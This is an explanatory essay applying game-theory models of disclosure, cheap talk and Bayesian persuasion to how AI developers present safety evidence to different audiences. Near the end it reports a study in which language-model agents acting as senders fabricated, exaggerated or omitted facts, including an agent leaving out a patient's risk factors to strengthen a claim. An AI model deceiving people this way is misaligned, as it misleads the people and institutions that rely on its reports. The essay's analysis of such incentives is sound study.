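# How developers can present the same safety evidence differently to regulators, customers and the public

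## One body of evidence and several audiences

The developer of a medicine, a car or an AI model tests its product before release and records what goes wrong afterwards. Other people make decisions that depend on those results. A regulator decides whether the product may go on sale, a customer whether to buy it, an investor whether to fund the company, and members of the public whether to use it, put up with it or press for stricter rules. Few of them see the full results, and all of them rely largely on what the developer tells them. Game theorists call the developer a sender and the others receivers, or audiences. The developer's evidence base is everything it has observed about safety, including results it has never reported.

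AI developers know much more than their audiences about what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this remains undisclosed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The audiences also need different information. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, point out that investors need to know about risks to a company's finances, governments about effects on society and the economy, and civil society groups about effects on people. A benchmark score that helps a customer may mean little to an investor. No single report can serve them all, so a developer has good reason to write several. But this also lets the developer pick for each audience the facts and wording most likely to bring about the decision it wants.

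### What a test result should do to a belief

Suppose that an AI model is either safe enough for release or not, and that a customer and a regulator both start by giving "safe enough" a probability of 0.6. That starting probability is their prior. Once they have heard from the developer they hold a new probability, the posterior, and Bayes' rule gives its correct value:

P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) / P(pass)

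Suppose the developer runs a test that 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe models pass. Out of 100 models like this one, 60 are safe and 54 of those pass; 40 are unsafe and 12 of those pass. A pass should therefore raise the audience's belief that the model is safe from 0.6 to 54/66, or about 0.82, and a failure should lower it to 6/34, or about 0.18. Weighted by how often each result occurs, these two posteriors average 0.6, the same as the prior. The average posterior equals the prior for every test, so an audience that understands the test cannot expect, before seeing the result, to become more confident. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that this equality is the only limit Bayes' rule places on the spread of posteriors a sender can produce.

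Suppose the customer will buy the product if the posterior is at least 0.7, and the regulator will permit its release if the posterior is at least 0.9. After the model passes one test, both have a posterior of 0.82, so the customer wants the product but the regulator refuses to permit its release. If the model passes a second, independent test of the same quality, the posterior rises to about 0.93 and both approve. The two agree completely about the evidence after one pass but disagree about what to do, so different decisions don't prove that anyone has told them different things.

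### Why the thresholds differ

An audience's threshold for accepting a model depends on B, what it gains by accepting a safe model rather than refusing it, and H, what it loses by accepting an unsafe one. If it believes the model is safe with probability p, accepting is worthwhile when p × B ≥ (1 − p) × H, or p ≥ 1/(1 + B/H). Medicine has used this formula for decades. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, who wanted to know how probable a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. They add that the answer depends on the values of whoever decides, since two patients may weigh a bleed against a blood clot differently. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, use the same idea in an experiment on communication and call the cutoff the persuasion threshold.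 A threshold of 0.7 means that the audience loses 7 by wrongly accepting for every 3 it loses by wrongly refusing, and a threshold of 0.9 means that it loses 9 for every 1.

The customer in the example counts the money it loses, the disruption and perhaps some complaints from its own users, but the regulator has to count everyone's losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as people whose likenesses appear in sexual images made without their consent. Adding these losses to H raises the threshold.

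In the model of drug approval in *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019), the company earns a fixed benefit from approval whether the drug is good or bad, while the regulator gains from a good drug and loses from a bad one. This is a strong assumption, since a company that sells a dangerous product may face lawsuits and lose its reputation. An earlier draft of the paper makes a weaker assumption that is still enough to create a conflict between the two: the company does not bear all the harm it causes, so it typically does better than the regulator when the product turns out bad.

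Regulators need not always be stricter than customers. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which error rate in clinical trials would minimize the expected harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting useful ones. Trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug passes. The best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no existing therapy in their analysis, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. These are error rates of a test, not degrees of belief after seeing the evidence, but setting a threshold for either involves the same weighing of harms. The standard of evidence should be lower where rejecting a useful product would do more harm, so a hospital buying diagnostic software could reasonably demand stronger evidence than the agency that licensed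 it.

The figures 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 are illustrative, and so is treating safety as a yes-or-no matter. A real regulator would struggle to put any number on p, because researchers cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviors. The ordering of the thresholds still applies to real cases, and a developer may need to shift one audience's beliefs much further than another's.

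### The developer's four levers

A developer that wants both audiences to say yes can try to influence their beliefs in four ways. Fréchette and colleagues classify three of these by whether the audience can check the message and whether the sender can commit to a way of reporting before learning the facts.

The easiest option is to make claims that nobody can check, such as "our internal reviewers are confident in this model". Economists call this cheap talk. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) defines it, the sender has the same messages available whatever the facts are, and hasn't committed to when it will use each one. The developer of an unsafe model can make the claim about its reviewers as easily as the developer of a safe one. If both would make it, the audience is equally likely to hear it in either case, so by Bayes' rule the audience's belief stays at 0.6. Whether such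 a claim can ever be informative depends on how closely the developer's interests match the audience's, and on who else is listening.

Withholding applies to evidence that the developer can hide but cannot fake, such as a full test record. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and the disclosure of such verifiable evidence as the two classic approaches to strategic communication, both dating from the early 1980s. Suppose the developer ran three independent tests of the kind described above and the model passed two and failed one. The full record supports a posterior of only 0.66, which is too low for either the customer or the regulator to say yes. If the developer reports only the two passes to an audience that believes no other tests were run, the posterior is 0.93. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes how AI suppliers can highlight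 favorable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks. An audience that suspects a missing third test will discount the claim, and how well withholding works depends heavily on the size of that discount.

The developer may also design the tests and the form of the report before any result exists. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate this with a prosecutor who decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, and who must then report the whole outcome honestly to the judge. The field this work began is called information design, or Bayesian persuasion. In the release example, suppose the developer switches to a laxer test that 95% of safe models and 50% of unsafe models pass. A pass now justifies only a 0.74 belief that the model is safe, but that is still enough for the customer to buy, and the chance of a pass has risen from 66% to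 77%. The customer can be right to buy even when they know exactly how lax the test is.

Finally, a developer can offer an interpretation of the evidence, which requires no control over the evidence itself. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) gives the example of an estate agent who tells buyers that prices in a neighborhood are high because of the schools. The agent is explaining prices the buyers already knew. Similarly, a developer whose audience has all three test results might argue that the failed test used an obsolete version of the model and should not count. If the audience agrees, its belief rises from 0.66 to 0.93, although the evidence has not changed. Framing is a broader term that covers interpretation as well as the choice of comparison and wording.

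Each lever becomes more flexible when the developer can send a private message to each audience instead of one public message to all of them. For example, the developer might give the regulator all three test results but give the customer only the two passes. The regulator would then hold a belief of 0.66 about the model, while the customer would hold a belief of 0.93 about the same model.

### Lying, selective truth and tailoring

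None of the four levers requires a lie in the usual sense. Under the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies when she makes a statement she believes is false and intends the person she is addressing to believe it. A developer that reports a faulty measurement in good faith has therefore not lied, and neither has one that keeps quiet about a failed test, because it has made no statement. Some philosophers and psychologists use broader definitions, which count as lying either withholding information with intent to deceive or making any statement meant to deceive, even a true one.

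*Artful Paltering*, by Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, distinguishes paltering from both lying and omission. Paltering means actively making truthful statements to create a mistaken impression. The owner of a car with a bad transmission would be lying if they claimed that the transmission works well, and omitting if they didn't mention it. A developer that says "The model passed two independent safety tests" is paltering if it knows of a third test and wants its listeners to assume there was none.

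*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines these distinctions precisely. Suppose a message means that the facts lie within a certain set of possibilities. The message is true if they do, a lie if they don't, and the whole truth if the set contains only the actual facts. A message deceives when it leaves the audience with beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have, so identifying deception requires knowing how the audience will respond. A developer does not know for certain whether its model is safe, but it does know its own record, so the record is the fair standard for judging its messages. The two-passes message is true but not the whole truth, and it deceives any audience that takes it to describe the entire record.

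Cheap talk is the method closest to lying, because nothing stops the sender from saying something false. But the sender doesn't need to lie. Sobel shows that in the standard cheap-talk model, every equilibrium outcome can also occur with a sender who tells only the truth, but tells it vaguely. Interpretation can also come close to lying. A developer is lying if it offers an explanation it believes to be false, but not if it picks the most favorable of several explanations it considers possible.

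Legitimate tailoring can look much like selective truth from outside. A notice for the public leaves out the statistics that a regulator needs, and a published report on dangerous capabilities should not contain instructions for using them. The difference lies in the effect on the reader's decision. Allison-Hope and Wallace take a standard from financial reporting, under which information is material if leaving it out or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to change what the report's main users decide. Replacing "the model gave usable synthesis steps in 4 of 50 attempts" with "the model sometimes gave dangerous help" loses precision, and cutting the steps themselves removes a hazard. In both cases the reader still learns that the safeguard failed, whereas cutting the failure would leave out material information.

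By this standard, the same omission can be harmless to one audience and serious for another. Suppose the omitted result would have lowered the posterior from 0.93 to 0.85. The customer would still have bought the product, but the regulator would have refused approval.

Non-disclosure is hardest to judge when there may be both good and bad reasons for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recognises that developers have legitimate reasons to keep their training data confidential, including intellectual property and security, but notes that non-disclosure can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Outsiders who see only that information is missing cannot tell which reason applies. One remedy is to take the final decision about disclosure away from the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much outside reviewers of AI companies should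 publish. Under one option, the developer has a limited time to correct factual errors in the evaluators' report and request redactions of sensitive information, while the evaluators keep editorial control.

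## When unverifiable claims to two audiences can be believed

An audience without outside reviewers may have only the developer's word. Some unverifiable claims are still credible, unlike the one about confident internal reviewers. For example, a developer that earns the same from two products has no reason to mislead a customer about which one suits the customer's work, so the customer can sensibly take its advice.

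### One audience

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much a sender can credibly tell one receiver when their interests only partly agree. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, use a simple version of Crawford and Sobel's model. Suppose the risk from a new AI system is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows θ, and a regulator chooses how tightly to restrict the system. The developer wants a restriction of θ and the regulator wants θ + b, where b is the regulator's bias relative to the developer. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual restriction and the one it wants.

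With b = 0, the developer can report its risk θ exactly and the regulator can believe it. With b = 1/8, exact reports are no longer credible. If the regulator believed them, a developer with a risk of 0.6 would face a restriction of 0.725, so it would report 0.475 to get the restriction of 0.6 it wants. A vaguer report can still be credible. For example, the developer could say "low" when its risk is below 0.75 and "high" when it is above. If the regulator hears "low", it expects a risk of 0.375 and sets a restriction of 0.5. If it hears "high", it expects a risk of 0.875 and sets a restriction of 1. A developer with a risk of exactly 0.75 is equally far from both restrictions. Developers with lower risks prefer 0.5 and those with higher risks prefer 1, so neither group gains by lying.

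The cutoff between "low" and "high" is 1/2 + 2b, where b is the bias. The cutoff rises with the bias and reaches 1 at b = 1/4, which leaves no room for "high", so the developer can convey nothing.

### Adding a second audience

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Farrell and Gibbons asked what changes when another interested party hears the same claim. Their model has two states of the world. In an AI example, a system is either highly capable (state 1) or not (state 2), and only the developer knows which. Investors decide whether to fund it heavily, and a regulator decides whether to oversee it strictly. If they knew the system was highly capable, the investors would fund it heavily and the regulator would oversee it strictly. If they knew it was not, they would do neither. Neither audience is affected by the other's decision.

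The developer's payoff has two parts, one from the investors and one from the regulator. If the investors act on a correct belief about the model, the developer gets v1 when the model is capable and v2 when it is weak. If they act on a mistaken belief, it gets zero from them. The payoffs w1 and w2 work the same way for the regulator. A negative value means that the developer would rather have that audience get the facts wrong.

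In a private conversation with the investors, telling the truth brings the developer v1 in state 1 and v2 in state 2, and a successful lie brings it zero. The investors can believe it only if neither v1 nor v2 is negative. The regulator can believe a private statement only if neither w1 nor w2 is negative. In public the developer has to tell both audiences the same thing, so it compares v1 + w1 with zero in state 1 and v2 + w2 with zero in state 2. Its public statement is credible if neither sum is negative.

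A developer that would be honest with each audience in private would also be honest with both in public, because if it loses nothing by being honest with either audience, it loses nothing overall. The reverse doesn't follow, because a large gain from honesty with one audience can outweigh a small loss with the other. Farrell and Gibbons distinguish five cases, shown here with illustrative payoffs.

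| Case | Investors (v1, v2) | Regulator (w1, w2) | Sums | Who can believe a private claim | Is a public claim credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | Both | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | (3, 3) | (−1, −1) | (2, 2) | Investors | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | (3, −1) | (−1, 3) | (2, 2) | Neither | Yes |
| Subversion | (1, 1) | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | Investors | No |
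| No communication | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (2, −2) | Neither | No |

Mutual discipline is the most surprising of these. Consider the claim "this model is highly capable" when v = (3, −1) and w = (−1, 3). Whatever the truth, the developer wants the investors to believe the claim and the regulator to disbelieve it. If it talks to the investors alone, the developer of a weak model gets −1 by admitting the weakness and 0 by making the claim, so the investors ignore the claim. If it talks to the regulator alone, the developer of a capable model gets −1 by making the claim and 0 by denying it, so the regulator ignores the denial. If it talks to both in public, the developer of a capable model gets 3 − 1 = 2 by telling the truth, the developer of a weak model gets −1 + 3 = 2, and either would get 0 by lying. A public lie deceives both audiences, and the developer loses more by deceiving one than it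 gains by deceiving the other.

Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a company that wants bond raters to think it is doing well and its labor union to think it is doing badly. But wanting two audiences to hold opposite beliefs is not enough to keep public claims honest. If v = (3, −3) and w = (−1, 1), the developer still wants this, but the sums are 2 and −2, so the developer of a weak model would publicly claim that it was capable. In the example that works, the stakes depend on which state is true: the investors' belief matters more when the model is capable, and the regulator's matters more when it is weak. This could happen if a capable model needed a great deal of capital to exploit, while a weak one would never earn enough to pay for strict oversight. If the stakes with each audience were the same in both states, one sum would always be the negative of the other, and the developer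 would be honest in both states only if both sums were exactly zero.

Safety claims usually belong in the table's last row. Customers, investors and regulators all treat a developer better when they think its product is safe, so adding another audience only increases the developer's incentive to lie. Without penalties or checks, a public claim that "our model is safe" is no more credible than a private one.

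A claim that is credible in private can also lose its credibility when made in public. Let v = (1, 1), perhaps because the developer and its investors are planning an expansion together and both need the facts, and let w = (−3, 1). The investors can believe a private statement. But in public, the developer of a capable model would get 1 − 3 = −2 by telling the truth and 0 by denying that its model is capable. It would therefore say the same thing as the developer of a weak model, so the investors would learn nothing. Farrell and Gibbons compare this to a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less frank if the candidate will read it.

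Small changes in the stakes can turn subversion into discipline. If v rises from (1, 1) to (4, 4), the sums become 1 and 5, and the regulator can believe a public statement that it would have to ignore if the developer made it privately.

### When the developer prefers to say nothing

Even if an honest public statement would be credible, the developer may not want to make one. Under the mutual-discipline payoffs, investors fund heavily if they put the probability that the model is highly capable at 0.5 or above, but the regulator imposes strict oversight only at 0.8 or above. If everyone starts at 0.6, a developer that stays silent gets both heavy funding and light oversight. This is worth 3 to the developer whether the model is capable or weak, compared with 2 from an honest public statement. Farrell and Gibbons expect such a sender to refuse to speak in public, though it may be happy to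 make meaningless statements in private.

The result changes if the regulator also acts at 0.5. Silence then leads to heavy funding and strict oversight, a combination worth 2 to the developer of a capable model and 0 to the developer of a weak one. The developer of a weak model can tell both audiences the truth and point out that it would have no reason to call its model weak if the model were capable. Farrell and Gibbons argue that audiences should accept this reasoning, and therefore expect honest public communication here. Their game-theoretic model alone doesn't guarantee honesty, because it always has another equilibrium in which both audiences ignore what the developer says.

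The choice between a public and a private statement can itself be informative. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) lets the sender make this choice after learning the facts. McLean finds that with three or more possible states of the world, the sender can sometimes do better by letting the choice depend on which state is true. A third state also makes it possible for each audience's presence to undermine communication with the other, which cannot happen with two states. In McLean's example, someone explains a plan to two potential sponsors who share its general aim but have opposite views on how to carry it out. Each sponsor can learn something in private, but nothing the planner says to both together is credible.

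### How much two audiences can learn

With two states and no randomizing, the developer reveals either everything or nothing. Goltsman and Pavlov allow for partial disclosure by adding a second receiver to the Crawford–Sobel model. Suppose a customer and a regulator each choose how tightly to restrict an AI model's use, with biases b1 and b2 relative to the developer. Also suppose the developer's total loss is the sum of its losses from the two decisions.

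If the customer's bias is 0 and the regulator's is 1/2, the developer can privately tell the customer the exact risk but can tell the regulator nothing. In public, the regulator's presence prevents the developer from informing the customer, so neither audience learns anything. If the customer's bias is instead −1/2 and the regulator's is still 1/2, the customer would restrict the model far less than the developer thinks wise. Neither audience can learn anything in private, because the developer would overstate the risk to the customer and understate it to the regulator. In public these incentives cancel, and the developer can report the exact risk to both.

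The average of the two biases explains both results. If the audiences believe a public report r, they choose r + b1 and r + b2. The developer minimizes the sum of its squared losses by setting r equal to θ − (b1 + b2)/2, so its report differs from θ by the average bias. Goltsman and Pavlov show that the developer communicates in public as though it faced a single audience with that average bias. The average is 1/4 for biases of 0 and 1/2, which is just enough to prevent communication, and 0 for biases of −1/2 and 1/2.

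The simple average assumes that the developer cares equally about both decisions. If the stakes are unequal and losses are squared, the average must be weighted. In the second example, a developer that cares three times as much about the customer as about the regulator would have a weighted bias of −1/4, and public communication would fail again.

The developer's choice between private and public messages depends on the audiences' average bias and how far apart their biases are. Private messages are at least as good as public ones when the average bias is large, because the developer may still be able to talk to the more moderate audience. Public messages are better when the average is small and the biases are far apart. If the average is small and the biases are fairly close, either can be better, and if the biases are identical, the two are equivalent.

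A mixture of public and private messages can convey more than either alone. In Goltsman and Pavlov's example with biases of 0 and 1/4, the sender publicly announces whether the risk θ is above or below about 0.73. If it is above, the sender also privately tells the unbiased receiver the exact value; if it is below, the sender says nothing more. The sender's expected loss is 0.129, compared with 0.135 from the best public arrangement and 0.146 from the best private one. The public announcement stops the sender from telling the unbiased receiver that the risk is high while telling the biased one that it is low. Saying nothing more after announcing a low risk also discourages lying, because a sender that falsely announces a low risk can't then tell the unbiased receiver the exact value.

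Goltsman and Pavlov also describe a firm that meets its lender privately only when business is very good or very bad. Shareholders can see that the meeting is happening, so they learn that business is at one extreme, but only the lender learns which. This combination of public and private messages can convey information even when the two audiences have identical interests and neither purely public nor purely private talk would convey any.

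In all these models each audience makes its own decision. *Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026) instead studies a committee, where a project goes ahead only if its proposer puts it forward and enough members accept. A proposer that wants the project has an incentive to send each member whichever private message is most likely to win a yes, so members learn nothing from private messages beyond the fact of the proposal. Public messages can achieve everything private ones can. When payoffs vary linearly with the facts, public messages can achieve strictly more if and only if two members each share some interests with the proposer but conflict with each other. The proposer can then pick one of the two at random and win that member's trust by publicly siding with them.

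### Laboratory tests

Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested the Farrell–Gibbons model on 48 Princeton students in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*. The sender saw a coin toss and reported heads or tails, truthfully or not. Each receiver then chose between two actions. The students first played 18 rounds in pairs, then 20 rounds in groups of three, in which the sender had to give both receivers the same message. Groups and roles changed at random every round. Each three-person game combined two of the earlier two-person games, so Battaglini and Makarov could measure the effect of adding a second receiver. Where the theory predicted that messages would carry no information, the researchers expected senders to tell the truth half the time and receivers to act on the message half the time.

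Mutual discipline worked almost exactly as the theory predicts. Senders told the truth 43% of the time in one private game and 63% in the other, but 94% of the time when they addressed both receivers at once. The receivers acted on the public message 95% and 92% of the time. But they were too trusting in private, where they acted on the message more than 80% of the time in both games.

In the subversion game, truth-telling fell from 97% in private to 80% in public, a much smaller fall than the theory predicts. The receiver who could trust the sender in private reacted far more strongly, following the message 97% of the time in private but only 22% in public. Receivers had only two actions to choose from, so those who didn't follow the message did the opposite of what it recommended, even though 80% of public messages were true.

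Receivers did worst under one-sided discipline. Senders told the truth 92% of the time in public, but the receiver whose interests conflicted with theirs acted on the message only 17% of the time, down from 56% in private. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these receivers focused on their own conflict with the sender and overlooked the other receiver, whose presence kept the sender honest. In the ten comparisons between private and public games, senders' behavior changed as predicted every time and receivers' behavior did so eight times. Receivers made fewer mistakes with practice, especially in games where a second receiver changed the right response.

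Other experiments are less encouraging. Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, also found that communicating publicly makes senders more honest, but much less so than theory predicts. Li and Peeters, in *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, studied a firm with a reason to understate demand to two potential competitors, where each competitor's profits depended on whether the other entered the market. The senders revealed more than theory predicts and the receivers noticed, but the receivers' entry decisions were no more efficient than they would have been without communication.

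### Relaxing the assumptions

Farrell and Gibbons leave out reputation and penalties. Suppose a false claim reduces the developer's payoff by an average of c, through a fine or lost future credibility. Honesty then requires only that no payoff or sum is below −c. In the mutual-discipline example, c = 1 would make both private claims credible, and in the subversion example, c = 2 would make the public claim credible. The cost may not need to be large. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves that cheap talk conveys nothing in its model when every type of sender wants the same response, but that an arbitrarily small cost restores some information if it differs across types. But a penalty for lying requires someone to discover the lie, which may be difficult if the claim concerns a rare failure.

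A developer that expects to deal with the same regulator for years has more reason to be honest. *The Confidence Game* (2026) recounts Sobel's 1985 finding that a sender may communicate more truthfully over repeated dealings to build credibility. The regulator might also threaten to ignore the developer for good after a lie, but doing so would deprive the regulator of information too, so both would have a reason to start again. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) shows that when the two sides can renegotiate in this way, repeated dealings cannot bring the receiver, here the regulator, close to its best outcome.

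Concern for reputation can even make reports less accurate. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) reviews models in which senders who want to appear expert slant their reports toward what the audience already believes. A developer might therefore hesitate to report a high risk to a regulator that expects a low one, for fear of looking incompetent.

The audiences also need to know a lot about the developer's incentives. Investors who know that v = (3, −1) but don't realize how much the regulator's opinion matters to the developer will dismiss a public claim that they ought to believe. The students in the laboratory made this kind of mistake even with the payoffs in front of them. Real investors would have to estimate the payoffs, and the developer has a reason to mislead them about those as well. In the models, the audiences also have no information of their own. *Informationally Robust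 Cheap-Talk* (2023) finds that even a tiny amount of private information held by the receiver can upset some cheap-talk equilibria.

Finally, private messages may not stay private. Suppose the developer makes a statement only to the investors, but the regulator hears of it with probability p and, if so, believes it. With the mutual-discipline payoffs, the developer of a weak model gains −1 + 3p by telling the truth instead of lying, so the investors can believe the statement once p reaches 1/3. With the subversion payoffs, the developer of a capable model gains 1 − 3p, so the investors can believe it only while p is no higher than 1/3. A rule that made the developer tell everyone at once would raise p to 1. Both audiences would learn the truth in the mutual-discipline example, but in the subversion example the investors could no longer believe a statement that they could have believed in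 private.

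## Withholding true results from some audiences

The audiences in those models could rely only on the developer's word. A developer with a checkable test record can instead choose who sees it. The benefit of this choice depends on what an audience concludes when it isn't shown the record, and two audiences may conclude different things.

### The unraveling argument

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that hiding bad evidence can be futile. Suppose a developer has run a safety test that gives a score between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), with every score equally likely. The developer can show an audience the true score or say nothing, and wants the audience's estimate of the score to be as high as possible.

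If no developer showed its score, the audience would estimate 0.5 for all of them. A developer with 0.8 would then gain by showing its score, as would every other developer above 0.5. Once they all do, the scores still hidden are below 0.5 and average 0.25. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by showing theirs, which lowers the average of the hidden scores to 0.125. The process stops only when every developer with a score above zero has shown it.

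Smith gives a short general proof in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose the audience estimates that a silent developer's score is s. Only developers with scores of s or less would stay silent, and their average score is below s. The estimate is therefore too high, and so is any other estimate above the worst possible score.

The argument requires that disclosure is free. It also requires that the audience knows the developer has a score, knows whether the developer wants to raise or lower the audience's estimate of it, and is suitably suspicious when the developer discloses nothing. If these conditions hold for both the customer and the regulator, both learn the score, and withholding it cannot make their beliefs differ. Smith calls the result "non-descriptive", since real firms do withhold information. Theorists have therefore asked which assumption fails, and with two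 audiences it may fail for only one of them.

### Costs of disclosure

Robert Verrecchia, who later surveyed the field in *Essays on Disclosure* (2001), added a cost of disclosure in 1983. The cost c might be an auditor's fee or the business lost when competitors learn something useful. A developer now shows its score only if the score is at least c higher than the audience's estimate for a silent developer. The lowest score it will show, T, satisfies

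T − c = average of all scores below T

If scores are uniformly distributed, the right-hand side is T/2, so T = 2c. At a cost of 0.1, developers hide every score below 0.2, and at a cost of 0.5 or more they disclose nothing.

The cost of disclosing results may depend on the audience. Giving a regulator the results in confidence might cost the developer almost nothing, while publishing them would help its competitors. If this cost, c, is 0 for the regulator and 0.2 for the public, the regulator sees every score and the public sees only those above 0.4. The public knows that a developer that doesn't publish its score scored below 0.4 and estimates 0.2, which is right on average, but it can't tell a developer with 0.35 from one with 0.05.

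Developers don't gain from disclosure on average. A rational audience's estimates average out to its prior whatever developers disclose, so the money spent on disclosure doesn't raise trust overall. Smith notes that a firm in this position would prefer to commit to never disclosing anything. Without such a commitment, a developer with a good score pays to disclose it because the audience would otherwise group it with developers that scored badly.

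The cost of disclosure cannot explain every case in which a firm withholds information. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) defined proprietary information as anything whose disclosure could change a firm's future earnings, before deducting senior managers' pay. An earnings forecast usually doesn't fit this definition, because releasing it moves the share price without changing what the firm will earn. Dye asked why managers are also reluctant to disclose this kind of information.

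### Doubt about whether a result exists

Dye's explanation was that investors may not know whether a manager has any information to disclose. A manager with nothing to report cannot prove that, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon extended the model in 1988.

Suppose the audience thinks the developer ran the test with probability q. If it did, it hides scores below some threshold x. A silent developer is then one of two kinds. With probability 1 − q it never ran the test, and its expected score is 0.5. With probability qx it ran the test and scored below x, and its expected score is x/2. The audience's estimate for a silent developer is the weighted average of the two:

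estimate = [(1 − q)/2 + qx²/2] / [(1 − q) + qx]

A developer that scored exactly x must be indifferent between showing its score and staying silent, so this estimate must equal x. Rearranging gives

qx² + 2(1 − q)x − (1 − q) = 0

and the solution is x = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Audience's probability that the developer ran the test (q) | Scores below this are hidden (x) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 |
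| 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 1.00 | 0 |

A regulator that knows the test took place (q = 1) sees every score. A member of the public who thinks there is an even chance that it took place (q = 0.5) sees only scores above 0.41. A developer with a score of 0.35 therefore shows it to the regulator but not to the public, who estimate it at 0.41. That difference is small, but if the score were 0.05, the regulator would know that the model had done terribly, while the public's estimate would still be 0.41.

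The score below which a developer withholds its result falls slowly as the audience grows more suspicious that the test was run. Even an audience that is 99% sure the developer ran the test never sees the worst 9% of scores, because it can't tell developers with very bad results from the few that really have nothing to show. Drug companies could rely on similar doubt when they left trials unpublished.

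The public in this model reasons correctly, and its estimate for silent developers is right on average. Smith cites a 2011 result by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that this is also the lowest estimate any disclosure policy could justify. For developers with q = 0.5, the public's estimate after silence would be 0.43 if it thought they hid only scores below 0.2, and 0.46 if it thought they hid everything below 0.8. An audience that doesn't know the developer's policy can therefore find the right estimate by assuming the policy that gives the lowest one.

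The example also assumes that the developer can speak to the regulator privately. Suppose instead that private disclosure is banned, so the developer must either publish the score or tell neither audience, and that it cares equally about both estimates. With q = 0.5 for the public, it now publishes only scores above about 0.28. The public sees scores between 0.28 and 0.41 that the developer would otherwise have hidden. But the regulator no longer sees the worst scores, those below 0.28, which it would have been told privately. It can only infer that they average 0.14.

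A good reputation doesn't make disclosure more likely in this model. Smith shows that if scores are normally distributed, the probability of disclosure doesn't depend on their mean or variance. The audience expects more from a developer with a strong record, so it may be disappointed by a result that would be good news from another developer.

How well the model fits depends on how sure the audience is that the firm has results to report. Smith considers it appropriate for biotechnology firms, whose trial results arrive at times investors can't predict, but doubts that it explains silence about earnings, since a firm must know something about its own earnings. A large AI developer has certainly run some safety tests, but outsiders are less likely to know whether it ran a particular one, such as a test of whether its AI helps novices make a pathogen. So q may be close to 1 for testing in general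 but much lower for the relevant test.

### Audiences that trust silence too much

An audience may know that a result exists and still fail to ask why it hasn't seen it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment with a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what they hadn't seen, at least without repeated feedback. Senders who said they expected receivers to be lenient withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average.

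A few trusting people can lead a developer to withhold low scores from everyone. Suppose scores are uniform, as before, and the whole audience knows about the test. A fraction n infers nothing from silence and estimates 0.5, while everyone else reasons correctly. If the developer cares about the average estimate, it hides scores below n/(1 + n). With n = 0.5, the threshold is 1/3. When the developer is silent, the skeptical half correctly estimates an average score of 1/6, but the trusting half still estimates 0.5. Unlike the public in Dye's model, the trusting half is wrong on average, and its presence also keeps the skeptics from learning the exact score.

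If repeated feedback helps, a regulator that reviews many products has an advantage over a customer who buys one, because the regulator may eventually learn the results that developers withheld earlier. A customer who never learns the missing score gets no feedback with which to correct their estimate.

AI systems now act as both sender and receiver in some of these exchanges. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) reports tournaments between five language-model agents in simulated recruitment, insurance claims and used-car listings. A sender agent chose which facts to state or omit, and a receiver agent with a limited budget chose which claims to check. One of the paper's measures, pessimism, is how far below the prior average a receiver estimates the facts that the sender omitted. Unraveling depends on this suspicion. Models that did well as senders often did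 worse as receivers, and senders switched between fabrication, exaggeration and omission as the scope for checking changed.

An audience that is suspicious of missing results also has to infer correctly what their absence means. In an illustration by Mahmud and colleagues, a hospital's agent reports a patient's lab test but omits the risk factors to make a stronger case about the symptoms. The insurer's agent is pessimistic about the missing risk factors, but it wrongly associates their absence with severe complaints and assesses the claim too favorably.

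### Reporting the best of many runs

A developer can also select results without the audience noticing that any are missing. Suppose a model's score on a safety test varies from run to run, following a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. The best of two runs averages 72.8, the best of ten 77.7 and the best of a hundred 82.5. The chance of at least one score above 75 rises from 16% with one run to 82% with ten. The developer can then truthfully report the best score and omit the rest, much as some AI developers have tried several versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best.

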